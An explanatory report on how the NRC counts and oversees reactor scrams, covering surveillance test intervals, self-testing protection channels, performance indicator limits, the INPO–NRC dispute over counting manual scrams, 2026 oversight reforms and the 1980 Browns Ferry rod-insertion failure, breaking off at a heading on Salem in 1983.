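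Many plants can now change test intervals without asking the NRC each time. *Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nguyen and Kitzmiller, 2016) describes the NRC-approved method. A plant first moves the intervals from its license into its own program. For each proposed change, analysts calculate the effect on the risk of core damage and of a large, early release of radioactive material, both for that change alone and combined with all earlier changes. They then triple the failure probabilities of the equipment concerned, including the probabilities of common-cause failures, and check whether the result still meets the risk limits. If it doesn't, the plant can still make the change, provided that the original result met the limits and a review panel finds other grounds for confidence. Afterward, staff monitor the equipment for new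 kinds of failure.

The Issue 112 changes would probably pass this test. Tripling the added risk from failures to scram turns a net risk reduction of 2 in 100 million into an increase of 8 in 100 million. That is still below 1 in 10 million, the method's limit for changes whose effects analysts can only bound roughly.

Counting all earlier changes together matters because small increases can add up. In the later model, ignoring the benefit of fewer trips, WCAP-14333 alone raised core damage frequency by 0.35 to 0.61 in a million, within the limit of 1 in a million that the TSTF document cites. The total increase from the original rules was 1.3 to 1.8 in a million, which exceeds that limit.

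### Equipment that tests itself

Digital equipment can find many faults without a technician. Muhlheim and colleagues give the example of Westinghouse's Eagle-21, which replaced the older channel electronics at some plants about 30 years ago. It continually compares its measurements with a precise reference and corrects any drift in its own electronics. A timer trips the channel if the processor stops resetting it. These checks run while the channel remains in the vote, so staff don't have to trip or bypass the channel to run them. But if a check finds a failure, the equipment can trip the channel, which leaves the plant with one-out-of-three voting until staff repair or bypass the channel.

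The benefit depends on diagnostic coverage, the share of failures that the self-tests detect. An international standard treats 60 percent as low coverage, 90 percent as medium and 99 percent as high. If staff repair detected faults quickly, only the undetected ones remain hidden until the next manual test:

q ≈ (1 − coverage) × λT/2.

If self-testing detects 90 percent of hidden faults, a channel that develops one such fault every ten years would be unavailable about 0.25 percent of the time with tests every six months. Without self-testing, it would be unavailable 0.4 percent of the time even with monthly tests.

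Plants have to show that self-tests detect the failures they are claimed to detect. Muhlheim and colleagues point out that coverage can never reach 100 percent, because engineers do not know every way equipment can fail. Their evaluation of the method at a working plant was limited because the full analysis needed proprietary information from the manufacturer. They recommend checking the self-tests periodically, unless a fault in them would be noticed without a check or would hardly affect risk. Software also creates a new common cause of failure, because the same error could disable every channel that runs the same program.

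The industry has since considered dropping some manual tests. A December 2023 Westinghouse report in the NRC's public files analyzes whether plants with newer digital equipment could stop doing routine channel checks and channel operational tests. It also examines individual component failures that the equipment cannot detect.

Better self-testing in the channels would reduce work and prevent some false trips, but it may do little to prevent failures to scram. Eide and colleagues estimated that Westinghouse plants with Eagle-21 electronics would fail to trip automatically 2.0 times in 100,000 demands, compared with 2.2 for plants with the older electronics. The estimates are close because most of the risk comes from the trains, breakers and control rods, which Eagle-21 does not replace.

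## How does the regulator count scrams and respond to the count?

A hidden fault in the protection system is more dangerous at a plant that often needs to scram. Since April 2000, the NRC has tracked scrams at each plant through its Reactor Oversight Process, which it uses to decide how closely to inspect each reactor. The process combines inspectors' findings with performance indicators, which compare a plant's record with fixed limits. According to the NRC's *Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* (2000), the agency first tried the process at nine sites in 1999. Plants voluntarily report their data every quarter, and inspectors check it.

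### The formula

The main scram indicator covers the last four quarters and adjusts for how long the reactor ran:

indicator = unplanned scrams while critical × 7,000 ÷ critical hours.

The regulator's count includes both automatic and manual scrams and is expressed per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. That is about 80 percent of a year, so a plant that runs that much and has three scrams in a year gets a value of 3. Most reactors now run more than that, so each scram adds a little less than one point.

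The first limit is 3.0 scrams per 7,000 critical hours. At a plant with 8,000 critical hours, three scrams give 3 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 2.6, which the NRC colors green. A fourth raises the value to 3.5, which is white. Three scrams exceed the limit at a plant with fewer than 7,000 critical hours, and two exceed it below about 4,670 hours.

NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which the industry developed with NRC staff, sets the reporting rules. Plants with fewer than 2,400 critical hours get no value, because a rate based on so little running time can be misleadingly high. This also means that one scram alone can never exceed the limit, since 7,000 ÷ 2,400 is 2.9. But the rule can hide a very poor record. San Onofre 3 had 21 scrams in 1983 but ran so little that it would have had no value under this rule, although the NRC would still have received the raw numbers.

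### What counts as an unplanned scram

A scram counts if the reactor was critical and the scram was not an intended part of a planned test or operation. The cause does not matter. A scram from a false signal counts the same as one from a lost feedwater pump, and plants had to count even the scrams that occurred in the summer 2003 blackout. The indicator therefore cannot show whether a plant's scrams were spurious or avoidable.

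Plants do not count manual scrams that complete a planned shutdown under normal procedures, if power is at or below 35 percent. They also do not count runbacks, unless a scram follows.

When a plant and its inspectors disagree, they can refer the case to a working group of NRC and industry staff. NRC's *Archived FAQs* collects the answers. One case concerned Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, where operators were restarting the reactor after refueling in November 2003. They declared it critical at 1:06 a.m. and began tests at very low power. A control rod then dropped into the core. The procedure required operators to insert all the rods if the reactor was no longer critical, and they tripped the reactor at 5:19.

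The inspectors wanted to count this scram. They argued that the reactor had been critical or very close to it throughout the tests, and that the control room log recorded it only as critical. They also pointed out that many disturbances stop the chain reaction shortly before the scram. The plant's owner, PSEG, replied that computer data showed the reactor was already subcritical when the rod dropped. The working group decided that the scram did not count, in an answer posted 17 months after the event.

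In December 2004, a software error at Oconee Unit 3 in South Carolina made the control system raise power unexpectedly. Operators lowered the power demand, and the system inserted the rods far enough to shut down the reactor. This shutdown did not count toward the scram indicator either, because the rods had moved at normal speed.

These rulings can matter a lot to a plant because one scram moves the indicator by nearly a third of the distance to the first limit. Some owners have asked for exemptions. The NRC's archive lists a request to exempt scrams during a turbine control upgrade at Grand Gulf in Mississippi.

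WANO's international indicator uses the same 7,000-hour scale. For many years it counted only automatic scrams, but WANO later added a version that includes manual ones. A plant with two automatic and two manual scrams in 8,000 critical hours would score 1.8 on the older WANO measure and 3.5 on the NRC's. WANO uses its figures to compare plants and set industry targets, whereas the NRC's figures can lead directly to more inspection. Some in the US industry objected to counting manual scrams, but the NRC continued to count them after pilot testing an alternative.

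### Where the limits come from

| Color | Indicator value | Basis for the limit | NRC response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3.0 | Normal range for the industry | Routine inspection, with the plant correcting its own problems |
| White | Above 3.0 | Outliers among plants | Increased oversight |
| Yellow | Above 6.0 | Core damage frequency up by 1 in 100,000 per year | Specific required actions |
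| Red | Above 25.0 | Core damage frequency up by 1 in 10,000 per year | Performance judged unacceptable |

To set the first limit, the NRC took each plant's highest recorded value and chose a round number that about 95 percent of plants stayed within. It rejected the average plus two standard deviations because a few very poor performers could have raised the limit for everyone. Risk models confirmed that scrams at the limit would raise a plant's core damage frequency by less than 1 in 100,000 per year.

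The two higher limits come from the risk models. The NRC had no numerical definition of unacceptable risk, so staff borrowed one from its rules for permanent changes to a plant, which do not allow an increase in risk of more than 1 in 100,000 per year. They reasoned that uncorrected poor performance would have the same effect as a permanent change. They set the red limit at an increase ten times as large. The NRC considers that even this increase would leave some margin before the public faced undue risk.

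The same limits apply to every plant, whatever its design.

The NRC combines all the indicators and inspection findings to place each reactor in one of five categories. A reactor in the top category receives only routine inspections. One white result moves it to the second, which adds a supplemental inspection. The lowest category leads to a shutdown. According to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025 and the other five were in the second. None of the five was there because of scrams. Their problems included water in a diesel generator's oil system and a poorly maintained public address system.

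### How much can the first limit detect?

The NRC has not changed the limit of 3.0 since the program began, although the average reactor now has only about 0.44 scrams a year. If scrams occur at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of exactly n in a year is

λⁿe^(−λ) ÷ n!

At the recent average scram rate, about 64 percent of reactors would have no scrams in a given year and 28 percent would have one. The table shows the chance that a reactor has at least four. A plant that runs most of the year exceeds the limit at four scrams.

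| Reactor's true scram rate | Scrams per year | Chance of four or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Recent average | 0.44 | 0.1% |
| Three times the average | 1.3 | 4.5% |
| Five times the average | 2.2 | 18% |
| Ten times the average | 4.4 | 64% |

Across 93 average reactors, chance alone would produce about one white result a decade, so a white result is now strong evidence that something is wrong. A green result is much weaker evidence that a plant is doing well, because a plant whose scram rate tripled would exceed the limit only about once in 22 years.

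A lower limit would catch more of these plants but also produce more false alarms. If two scrams in a year were enough to flag a plant, the NRC would have a 38 percent chance each year of catching the plant whose rate had tripled. It would also flag about seven average reactors every year. Engineers face the same trade-off when they choose a setpoint.

The NRC can tolerate a weak first limit because a few extra scrams add little risk on their own. But a rising scram rate may be a symptom of poor maintenance or management, and the scram indicator is a poor early warning of those problems. When NRC staff tested the original set of indicators on 17 plants they had already rated, the set separated the best plants from the worst but was less useful for those in between. Two indicators other than scrams, unplanned power changes and safety system failures, matched the staff's earlier ratings most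 closely.

### Power changes that stop short of a scram

The power-change indicator counts unplanned changes of more than 20 percent of full power, again per 7,000 critical hours. A plant that uses a large runback to avoid a scram records a power change instead, so the disturbance still appears in the published figures. The indicator's only limit is 6, based on the industry's average and spread in the mid-1990s.

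A power change is unplanned if the plant began it less than 72 hours after discovering the problem. NEI chose this period because plants typically need about that long to assess a fault and prepare the repair. The cutoff also gives plants a reason to wait, since a plant that discovers a slow pump leak can avoid having a power reduction counted by delaying it until the fourth day. Plants must keep evidence of when they discovered each problem.

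The 20 percent limit causes disputes too. After a runback at the Hatch plant in Georgia, power settled after falling by just under 20 percent. Operators then held it between about 78 and 82 percent while xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) reports that the industry does not think the later drift in power should count toward the 20 percent.

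### Scrams with complications

The complications indicator picks out scrams that were harder to recover from. It replaced an earlier indicator in 2007 that covered only scrams in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. The NRC lists six areas in which a problem can make a scram complicated:

- control of the chain reaction
- pressure control in a boiling water reactor, or the turbine trip in a pressurized water reactor
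- power to the emergency electrical equipment
- the start of emergency water injection
- the availability of main feedwater
- the need for emergency procedures beyond those for an ordinary scram

This indicator counts complicated scrams over four quarters, without adjusting for running time. A count of two turns it white. It has no yellow or red limit because the NRC could not link the count directly to risk.

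### Are the backup systems ready?

Another measure, the Mitigating System Performance Index, covers the systems that protect the core after something goes wrong. The NRC and the industry adopted it in 2006. Plants calculate it separately for emergency power, high-pressure water injection, heat removal (auxiliary feedwater in pressurized water reactors), residual heat removal and cooling water.

For each system, the plant compares how often the equipment was out of service and how often it failed over the last three years with an industry baseline. A simplified risk model converts the difference into a change in core damage frequency. The result turns white above 1 in a million per year, yellow above 1 in 100,000 and red above 1 in 10,000. It can also turn white if a component fails too many times, even when the calculated risk is lower.

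The index therefore covers whether the plant could cope after a scram, a part of the risk calculation that the scram count leaves out. A plant with one scram and a broken auxiliary feedwater pump could be worse off than one with three scrams and sound equipment.

### A low count does not show that the reactor can scram

The five systems in the index do not include the reactor protection system. The scram count does not fill this gap, because it omits cases where the reactor should have shut down but did not.

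Suppose a plant has 0.44 disturbances a year that require a scram, and its protection system fails 2.2 times in 100,000 demands, as Eide and colleagues estimated for a common Westinghouse design. If the system became 100 times less reliable, the expected number of automatic scrams would fall only from 0.440 to 0.439 a year, which would look like a slight improvement.

At Diablo Canyon in 2002, operators had to scram the reactor by hand because the automatic trip did not act. Under the NRC's rules, this counts as one unplanned scram, the same as if the automatic trip had worked.

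Successful scrams provide some evidence that the equipment works, but there are now few of them. Even if all 41 scrams in an average recent year went perfectly, they would show only that the chance of failure per demand is below about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That limit is more than 3,000 times the estimate by Eide and colleagues.

One other indicator covers shutdown equipment, by counting events that prevented, or could have prevented, a safety function, including shutting down the reactor. But it turns white only after more than five such events in a year at a pressurized water reactor, or more than six at a boiling water reactor. A single failure of the shutdown function would leave it green, so the NRC has to rely on inspections and event reviews to respond.

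### The proposal to drop the complications indicator

In April 2026, NEI asked the NRC to abolish the complications indicator. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) argues that the indicator adds nothing useful because every complicated scram is already in the main scram count. The NRC also inspects every unplanned scram and can send a special team after a serious one. Riti adds that the indicator only confirms problems after they occur.

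NEI also objects that the indicator's limit is not based on risk and that plants disagree about what the indicator covers. Since 2022, four of the eight reporting questions sent to the NRC have concerned complicated scrams. Some arise from differences in reactor design. The AP1000, a newer Westinghouse reactor, relies on passive safety systems, and its response to a scram can meet the criteria for a complicated scram without being especially dangerous. NEI also cites the 2024 ADVANCE Act and a 2025 executive order, which direct the NRC to make oversight more efficient and reduce unnecessary burdens.

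The main scram indicator already counts complicated scrams, but it doesn't always trigger the same response as the complications indicator. A plant with two complicated scrams and 8,000 critical hours scores 1.8 on the main indicator, which is green, and 2 on the complications indicator, which is white. Without the complications indicator, its scrams would not automatically bring more oversight.

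The lack of a risk basis is also a weaker objection than it seems, because the main indicator's own first limit was chosen to mark outliers. The burden looks modest too, at about one reporting question a year across the industry.

NRC tests of the indicator give some support to both sides. It flagged every scram on the agency's list of potential accident precursors from 2003 to mid-2004 for which there was enough information, and every scram that had prompted a special inspection from 2005 to mid-2006. This suggests it identifies the serious cases, but the NRC had already found those by other means. The indicator's main advantage is that two such scrams in a year trigger a response without anyone first having to decide that the plant did something wrong.

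NEI also wants to end the Mitigating System Performance Index. If the NRC accepted both proposals, it would still publish how often each reactor scrams, but it would lose the indicators that show how difficult the recovery was and how ready the main backup systems were.

At the April 23 meeting, the NRC acknowledged receiving the two papers, according to Benney, but did not decide on them. The NRC's published agenda for its July meeting again listed their status for discussion, and the agency does not appear to have announced a decision since.

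### Other changes in 2026

NRC staff had planned to review all the indicators together, but in February 2026 they proposed considering them one at a time. In a published vote, one commissioner called this "a missed opportunity" to design a system that would also suit new kinds of reactors.

*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commission's decision in January that several white results together will no longer move a reactor from the second category to the third. A plant that turned white for both its scram rate and its complicated scrams would therefore stay in the second category. White inspection findings that a plant identifies itself will no longer affect its category, but inspectors will still follow them up.

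In March, the commission approved a smaller program of routine inspections. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the reduction in safety inspection resources at about 38 percent and calls the changes the most substantial since the process began in 2000. New procedures took effect on July 1. Every three years, teams now inspect engineering and how plants find and correct their own problems. The NRC also moved its checks of plants' indicator data into other inspections.

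In June, the NRC revised how inspectors decide whether a problem is more than minor. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that inspectors now apply numerical limits and fixed questions early in the process, which may screen out lower-risk issues sooner.

These changes weaken NEI's case for dropping the complications indicator. The NRC still follows up every scram, but the proposal relies on inspections to replace the indicator, and the agency is now doing fewer inspections. In a September letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the signers questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety. They asked for a full list of the changes, with the reasons for each, within 15 days.

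## Does counting scrams make operators slow to shut a reactor down?

The NRC's main indicator counts manual scrams the same as automatic ones, so operators who shut down a troubled reactor by hand worsen their plant's record. If that makes them hesitate, the published figures may not show it, because nobody counts the scrams that operators considered and decided against. INPO warned of this danger in 1985, long before the present indicator existed, and argued with the NRC about it for years.

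### INPO's warning

In July 1985 INPO's president, Zack Pate, complained to the NRC about the agency's growing pressure on utilities to reduce scrams. He called it "a delicate matter" to reduce unnecessary scrams without ever losing a necessary one. INPO repeated the warning in 1986, 1987 and 1988, and explained it most fully in the September 1989 letter that Taylor passed to the commissioners.

According to the letter, counting scrams could weaken protection by making operators hesitate to start one and technicians less cautious when they adjust or calibrate instruments. Pate expected regulatory pressure to eventually prevent a scram that a reactor needed.

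Pate drew a comparison with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration requires certain equipment to work before a flight leaves but does not press crews to keep to the schedule. Jerome Lederer, a former NASA safety director whom Pate quoted, blamed the deaths of many early airmail pilots on the post office, which had to prove to Congress that airmail was reliable.

INPO reviewed 61 recent NRC assessments of plant performance and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams or scram rates. When a plant's rate seemed high, the NRC usually stated or implied that the plant should lower it. In an August 1989 assessment, the NRC judged a plant's efforts to reduce trips ineffective because its two reactors had tripped 16 times, compared with seven in the previous period.

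Scrams could also affect how the NRC treated a plant. In 1986 a utility's chief executive told INPO that the NRC was cutting inspections at certain plants in its region and would not add inspections unless scrams or personnel errors increased. In 1988 the trade press reported that the NRC had put one reactor on its list of problem plants because the reactor had scrammed many times.

All this gave plants a reason to care about the count, but it doesn't show that operators behaved differently. INPO wrote that operators had been slow to start a manual scram in a number of events since early 1988. It named no plants and conceded that the delays "cannot be directly attributed to NRC pressure," though it noted that NRC assessments had emphasized scrams at most of the plants involved.

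That overlap is weak evidence because about 61 percent of the assessments INPO reviewed mentioned scrams. We would expect the assessments of most of these plants to mention them even if the delays had nothing to do with the NRC. With five plants, for example, there would be about a 70 percent chance of finding a mention at three or more. INPO needed to show that delays were more common where the NRC had emphasized scrams than elsewhere.

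INPO also pressed utilities to reduce scrams. It compared their results and asked each one to set goals for 1990. In 1988 it told chief executives that fewer automatic scrams, better thermal performance and less radioactive waste were together saving the industry an estimated $900 million a year. Pate defended INPO by saying that it discussed its figures mainly with senior executives, used a broad set of measures and did not publish counts of manual scrams. But executives with a scram goal can pass the pressure on to control room operators, so the NRC was only one possible source of it.

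INPO asked the NRC to stop tracking and publishing manual scrams and to remove every reference to performance indicators from its assessments.

### The NRC's reply

The NRC replied on October 27, 1989, that it knew of no plant that had acted unsafely because of the agency's indicators. It said that if INPO knew of one, INPO should tell the plant's senior managers and the NRC. It also said managers were responsible for not putting undue pressure on their staff, whether they used INPO's indicators or anyone else's. It pointed out that an industry training academy had just published a cover article called "Stopping Scrams," about a plant whose scram reduction program had won an award from the American Nuclear Society.

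The NRC accepted part of INPO's argument, and at the time it left manual scrams out of its indicator program so that operators would not hesitate. It still studied them and included them in Bell and O'Reilly's 1989 review, with a warning that doing so should not interfere with operators' duty to put safety first.

One reason the NRC gave for studying manual scrams was that they can reveal other faults. In February 1983, the investigation of a manual scram at Salem found that the automatic trip had failed. The same failure had happened three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because the plant had not looked closely enough at that day's manual scram. The NRC also wanted to find cases in which operators should have scrammed sooner.

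The agency also thought spurious trips could cause problems. Since January 1984, it had identified 43 in which equipment failures or human errors complicated the recovery.

The NRC's statement that it knew of no unsafe act is not strong evidence either, because an operator who delayed a scram to protect the plant's record would have little reason to say so. Both organizations had better evidence about a different count, the backlog of maintenance work. INPO reported that after an NRC regional office stressed reducing the backlog at one plant, staff became reluctant to submit repair requests. INPO's evaluators then found that an exceptionally large share of the defects they identified were missing from the plant's work-order system.

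The NRC replied that this plant had reacted inappropriately. But the NRC's own staff had found that plants were manipulating such measures, especially when they had goals to meet and could see how they compared with other plants.

These findings make INPO's fear about scrams more credible because they show nuclear plant staff changing their behavior to improve a count, but they do not show how often this happened with scrams. Staff can easily leave a repair request unwritten, and the consequences may never appear, whereas an operator who holds back a scram has to watch a disturbance continue, and the automatic system may trip the reactor anyway.

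### What each count rewards

A scram count can encourage operators to scram a reactor earlier or later, depending on which scrams it includes. Suppose a disturbance is under way and operators can either scram the reactor now or wait. If they wait, the plant recovers without a scram with probability r, and otherwise the reactor trips automatically. The table shows the expected number of scrams on the plant's record.

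| What the count includes | Scram by hand now | Wait | Choice that gives the lower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams only | 0 | 1 − r | Scram now |
| Automatic and manual scrams | 1 | 1 − r | Wait |

If a plant has a 20 percent chance of recovering without a scram, waiting adds 0.8 automatic scrams on average. When only automatic scrams count, operators have a reason to scram the reactor manually at once, which adds none. When manual scrams count too, acting at once adds 1, so operators have a reason to wait, but it lowers the count by only 0.2 on average. If an automatic scram is certain, counting both kinds gives operators no reason to wait.

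Counting only automatic scrams therefore gives operators less reason to hesitate, but it makes the figures less reliable. The NRC warned in 1989 that a plant could replace automatic scrams with manual ones, lowering its count while the number of disturbances stayed the same or rose. The agency had seen one possible case of this.

Operators also have reasons to wait that are unrelated to the count, such as the days of output a plant loses after a scram. For most plants, one more scram would leave the NRC's indicator green, so the count should matter most at a plant that has already had three scrams in the past year. If scrams occur at random and at the same average rate at every reactor, about 5 percent of reactors would have been in that position at any time in 2000. At the recent average rate, about 1 percent would be.

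### The dispute in 2000

When the NRC designed its new oversight process, it included manual scrams in the indicator. NEI asked the agency to remove them in a letter dated March 13, 2000, less than three weeks before the process was due to start across the industry. NEI's representative had not mentioned the subject at a public meeting with the commissioners a few days earlier.

NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000) records that all five commissioners voted to keep manual scrams in the indicator for the start of the program and asked the staff to review the question quickly. Chairman Meserve wrote that the people who developed the indicators had discussed the issue at length without seeing a meaningful disincentive to scram. Changing the count at the last minute would also have made it difficult to adjust the limits.

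Commissioner Merrifield had raised the issue a year before, when representatives of the NRC staff, NEI and the Union of Concerned Scientists agreed that manual and automatic scrams carried the same risk. None of them expressed concern about side effects. Merrifield had since asked many plant managers, who expressed no concern either. But managers may not know whether their operators hesitate, so their answers could not rule this out.

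Commissioner Diaz also voted to go ahead, but had argued for several years that merely counting manual scrams could unduly restrict operators' safety actions. Diaz wanted the NRC to focus on what had led an operator to scram, and to make clear to plants that they were responsible for safety, "PIs or no PIs" (performance indicators).

NEI then drafted a substitute. *Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000* (Spector, 2000) includes the first version, which was meant to replace the count of scrams with a count of conditions that required a rapid shutdown, such as a loss of feedwater or a reading about to pass a trip setpoint. The draft defined a rapid shutdown as one completed within 15 minutes of when such conditions began. Read literally, it would not have counted a shutdown that took 16 minutes because the operators were slow to act.

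NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) describes the version that the NRC agreed to test. That version counted "unplanned reactor shutdowns" in response to abnormal conditions. The 15 minutes now began when operators or equipment started to shut down the reactor, whether by using control rods, adding boron to absorb neutrons, or opening the trip breakers. This change removed the incentive to start a shutdown late.

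However, a manual scram made in response to a fault still counted under the substitute, so operators who expected the plant to recover could still keep the count down by waiting. Under the existing indicator, operators could also avoid a count by driving the rods in at normal speed instead of scramming, but the substitute would count such a shutdown if it took 15 minutes or less.

At the same June meeting, the NRC and the industry discussed a similar concern, this time the NRC's, that the power-change indicator would lead plants to tolerate faults until the 72-hour cutoff had passed. The industry answered that there was no firm evidence of this. NEI was thus asking for a kind of evidence that INPO had been unable to supply about manual scrams.

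### What the pilot could test

Plants with 21 reactors volunteered for the pilot, which ran for six months from October 2000. They reported the same eight scrams under both measures, according to the NRC (2002). The staff also reviewed the 92 scrams that occurred in 2000 before the pilot and found 13, or 14 percent, that the substitute measure would probably have missed.

The perfect match in the pilot was therefore weak evidence that the two measures were equivalent. A substitute that misses 14 percent of scrams would still have about a 30 percent chance (0.86⁸) of catching all of eight scrams.

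A simple clarification would have restored six of the 13 missing scrams to the count. The working group of NRC and industry staff could not find a similar clarification for the other seven. The NRC concluded that the substitute indicator would be less complete, harder to report accurately and no better at avoiding side effects, so it kept the existing one.

The pilot was a reasonable way to compare definitions, and it revealed a fault in the older indicator for scrams with a loss of normal heat removal. Plants reported two such events under the revised wording and none under the old, although the old wording should have covered both. The NRC adopted the revised definition.

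But the pilot could not show whether either measure made operators hesitate. The NRC continued to assess the volunteer plants on the existing indicator and set no limits for the substitute, so a manual scram counted against a plant exactly as it had before, and operators had no new reason to behave differently. The NRC relied on the substitute's definition, not on operators' behavior, when it judged that the substitute left the incentive to hesitate in place. That judgment was probably correct, because manual scrams would still have added to the count.

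To test whether counting manual scrams changed operators' behavior, the NRC would have had to stop counting them at some plants and compare those plants with the rest. Six months would have been much too short, because even if 40 percent of the eight scrams had been manual, the whole pilot would have yielded only about three manual scrams. Simulator exercises could provide far more data. Trainers could measure how long crews took to scram after their procedures called for it, and whether they took longer when they believed the scram would count against the plant.

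### The manual share of scrams

If counting scrams had made operators broadly reluctant to shut reactors down, we would expect manual scrams to have fallen faster than automatic ones. When an operator holds off on a manual scram, the reactor either scrams automatically or does not scram at all, and either outcome lowers the manual share of scrams.

The share has instead tripled, from 13 percent in 1983 to 40 percent in NukeWorker's tally since 2011.

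Widespread hesitation is hard to reconcile with these figures. Of every 100 scrams, 40 are manual. If operators now held back half of the manual scrams they should start, and the reactor tripped automatically each time, another 40 should have been manual, making the proper share 80 percent. If the plant instead recovered each time without a scram, the proper share would be 80 out of 140, or 57 percent. In either case, something else would have had to raise the manual share even more than the figures show.

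The share also depends on how much time operators have, as Eisenhut's figures for 1983 suggest.

| Reactors | Automatic scrams per reactor | Manual scrams per reactor | Manual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and Wilcox | 6.3 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Westinghouse | 6.3 | 0.69 | 10% |
| Boiling water reactors | 4.6 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Combustion Engineering | 6.0 | 1.5 | 20% |

The seven Babcock and Wilcox reactors had one manual scram among them all year. Eisenhut suggested that these reactors respond so quickly to trouble in the feedwater and turbine systems that they often trip automatically before an operator can act, though he thought the explanation needed further study. San Onofre 3 raised the Combustion Engineering average considerably, with seven of that group's 16 manual scrams. All these plants had the same regulator, so the manual share can vary without any difference in regulatory pressure.

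The rise in the manual share since 1983 may therefore reflect a change in the kinds of disturbances plants have. Redundant controls can prevent many sudden electronic failures, but they don't stop a bearing from overheating, which often gives operators time to act. If plants eliminated more of the fast faults than the slow ones, the manual share would have risen without operators becoming more willing to scram.

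Some operators may also have learned to scram manually just before an automatic trip. For many years INPO and WANO counted only automatic scrams, which rewarded doing so. If operators did this, the higher share of manual scrams would be a sign that counting does affect them, but can lead them to shut the reactor down sooner.

Occasional hesitation would not show up in the totals. US operators have started about 20 scrams a year since 2011. Missing one necessary scram each year would lower the total only from 21 to 20, while chance alone typically changes such a number by four or five from one year to the next. The figures are evidence against a general reluctance to scram, but INPO predicted that pressure would eventually prevent a necessary scram, and a single case would fulfill that prediction.

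A closer test would compare the share of scrams that were manual just before and just after April 2000, when the NRC's indicator began counting manual scrams. A sudden fall would support INPO's concern. The figures for 1983 and for the years since 2011 are too far apart in time to show whether there was one.

### Why operators have delayed

Operators sometimes delay a scram because they have a reasonable chance of avoiding it. The crews at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2009 and Wolf Creek in 2010 tried to match power to the available feedwater before they decided to scram. They had a practical reason to wait, whether or not anyone counted the scram.

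When the automatic trip did not act at Diablo Canyon in 2002, the crew scrammed the reactor by hand in about a minute. The NRC had been counting manual scrams for almost two years by then. The count evidently did not keep this crew from acting promptly, but one case cannot show how other crews respond.

Callaway had a much longer delay on October 21, 2003. Drey (2013), a board member of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, sent the NRC's chairman a critical paper about the delay and asked whether the agency agreed with it. Lawrence Criscione, a former Callaway operator who had become an NRC engineer, wrote the paper, but it gave his own views, not the agency's.

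According to Criscione, the reactor was at very low power when a sharp rise in temperature stopped the chain reaction at about 10:18 a.m. The control rods stayed in their operating positions, and only the buildup of xenon kept the chain reaction from restarting. At 11:25 an instrument that measures very low power switched on automatically. Operators did not begin inserting the rods until about 12:05, 107 minutes after the chain reaction stopped.

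Operators testified under oath that they had known about the shutdown soon after it happened, but Criscione reports that the NRC thought they had not noticed until 11:25. He also reports that the NRC found nothing in their other work to justify waiting another 40 minutes. He alleges that they left the rods out during those 40 minutes to conceal the event from senior managers. He accepts that the risk of core damage was substantially lower than it would have been over the same period at full power.

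The scram count does not explain this delay well. Because the reactor was no longer critical, inserting the rods after 10:18 would not have added to the NRC's indicator, even if the operators had used the scram switch. If Criscione's allegation is right, the operators were worried about what their managers would think of the event, and removing manual scrams from the indicator would not have changed that.

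The failure to record the event may have done more harm than the delay. The crew did not enter it in the plant's corrective action program, and nobody else did until 2007. In June 2005 the reactor shut itself down in much the same way, and Callaway lost 31 hours of generation. Criscione thinks the second shutdown would probably not have happened if the plant had changed its procedures after the first, as it did in 2007.

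## Did the equipment that shuts reactors down stay reliable?

However promptly operators decide to scram a reactor, shutting it down depends on breakers, valves and control rods that rarely have to act. This equipment failed at two US plants in the early 1980s. Neither failure is known to have resulted from efforts to reduce scrams, and both happened before the industry's joint program began in 1985. The failures show how shutdown equipment can stop working without anyone noticing, and they led to rules that still apply.

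### Browns Ferry, 1980

On June 28, 1980, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama, were shutting down for a scheduled outage. They lowered power to about 36 percent and pressed the scram buttons. All 185 control rods should have been fully inserted into the core within about five seconds, but 76 stopped short. *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough* (Lochbaum, 2015) reports that instruments showed the chain reaction continuing on one side of the core. It took three more scrams to insert every rod, according to Lochbaum's 2018 commentary.

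| Scram | Minutes after the first | Rods still not fully inserted |
|---|---|---|
| First, manual | 0 | 76 |
| Second, manual | 6 | 59 |
| Third, manual | 8 | 47 |
| Fourth, automatic | 14 | 0 |

During a scram, the rods' pistons expel water into the discharge volume, a set of large pipes that should be empty beforehand. Browns Ferry had one set for each half of the core. NRC's *Issue 41* traces the failure to water that had already collected in the east set. The rods on that side began to move, but the water they expelled soon filled the remaining space and stopped them. Some of the water drained between attempts, so each new scram moved the rods further. Investigators think something had blocked the vent or drain, but they never found it.

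Level switches should have tripped the reactor before too much water collected in the discharge volume. The switches were in a lower tank, connected to the discharge volume by long pipes. Investigators later found that at many plants, water flowed through these pipes into the tank more slowly than it drained out. The discharge volume could therefore fill while the tank stayed almost empty, and the switches would not detect the water.

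The investigation led other plants to check their equipment, and several found faults. At Hatch Unit 2 in Georgia, two of the four level switches had collapsed floats. Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut lacked a relay connection that keeps operators from resetting a scram before the rods have had time to insert. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, incorrect parts had disabled the backup scram valves on both reactors.

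The NRC and the owners agreed on a permanent fix. Plants would improve the flow of water to the tank, add level sensors of a different type, and protect the sensors from the surge of water during a scram. They expected to finish by 1985.

### Salem, 1983

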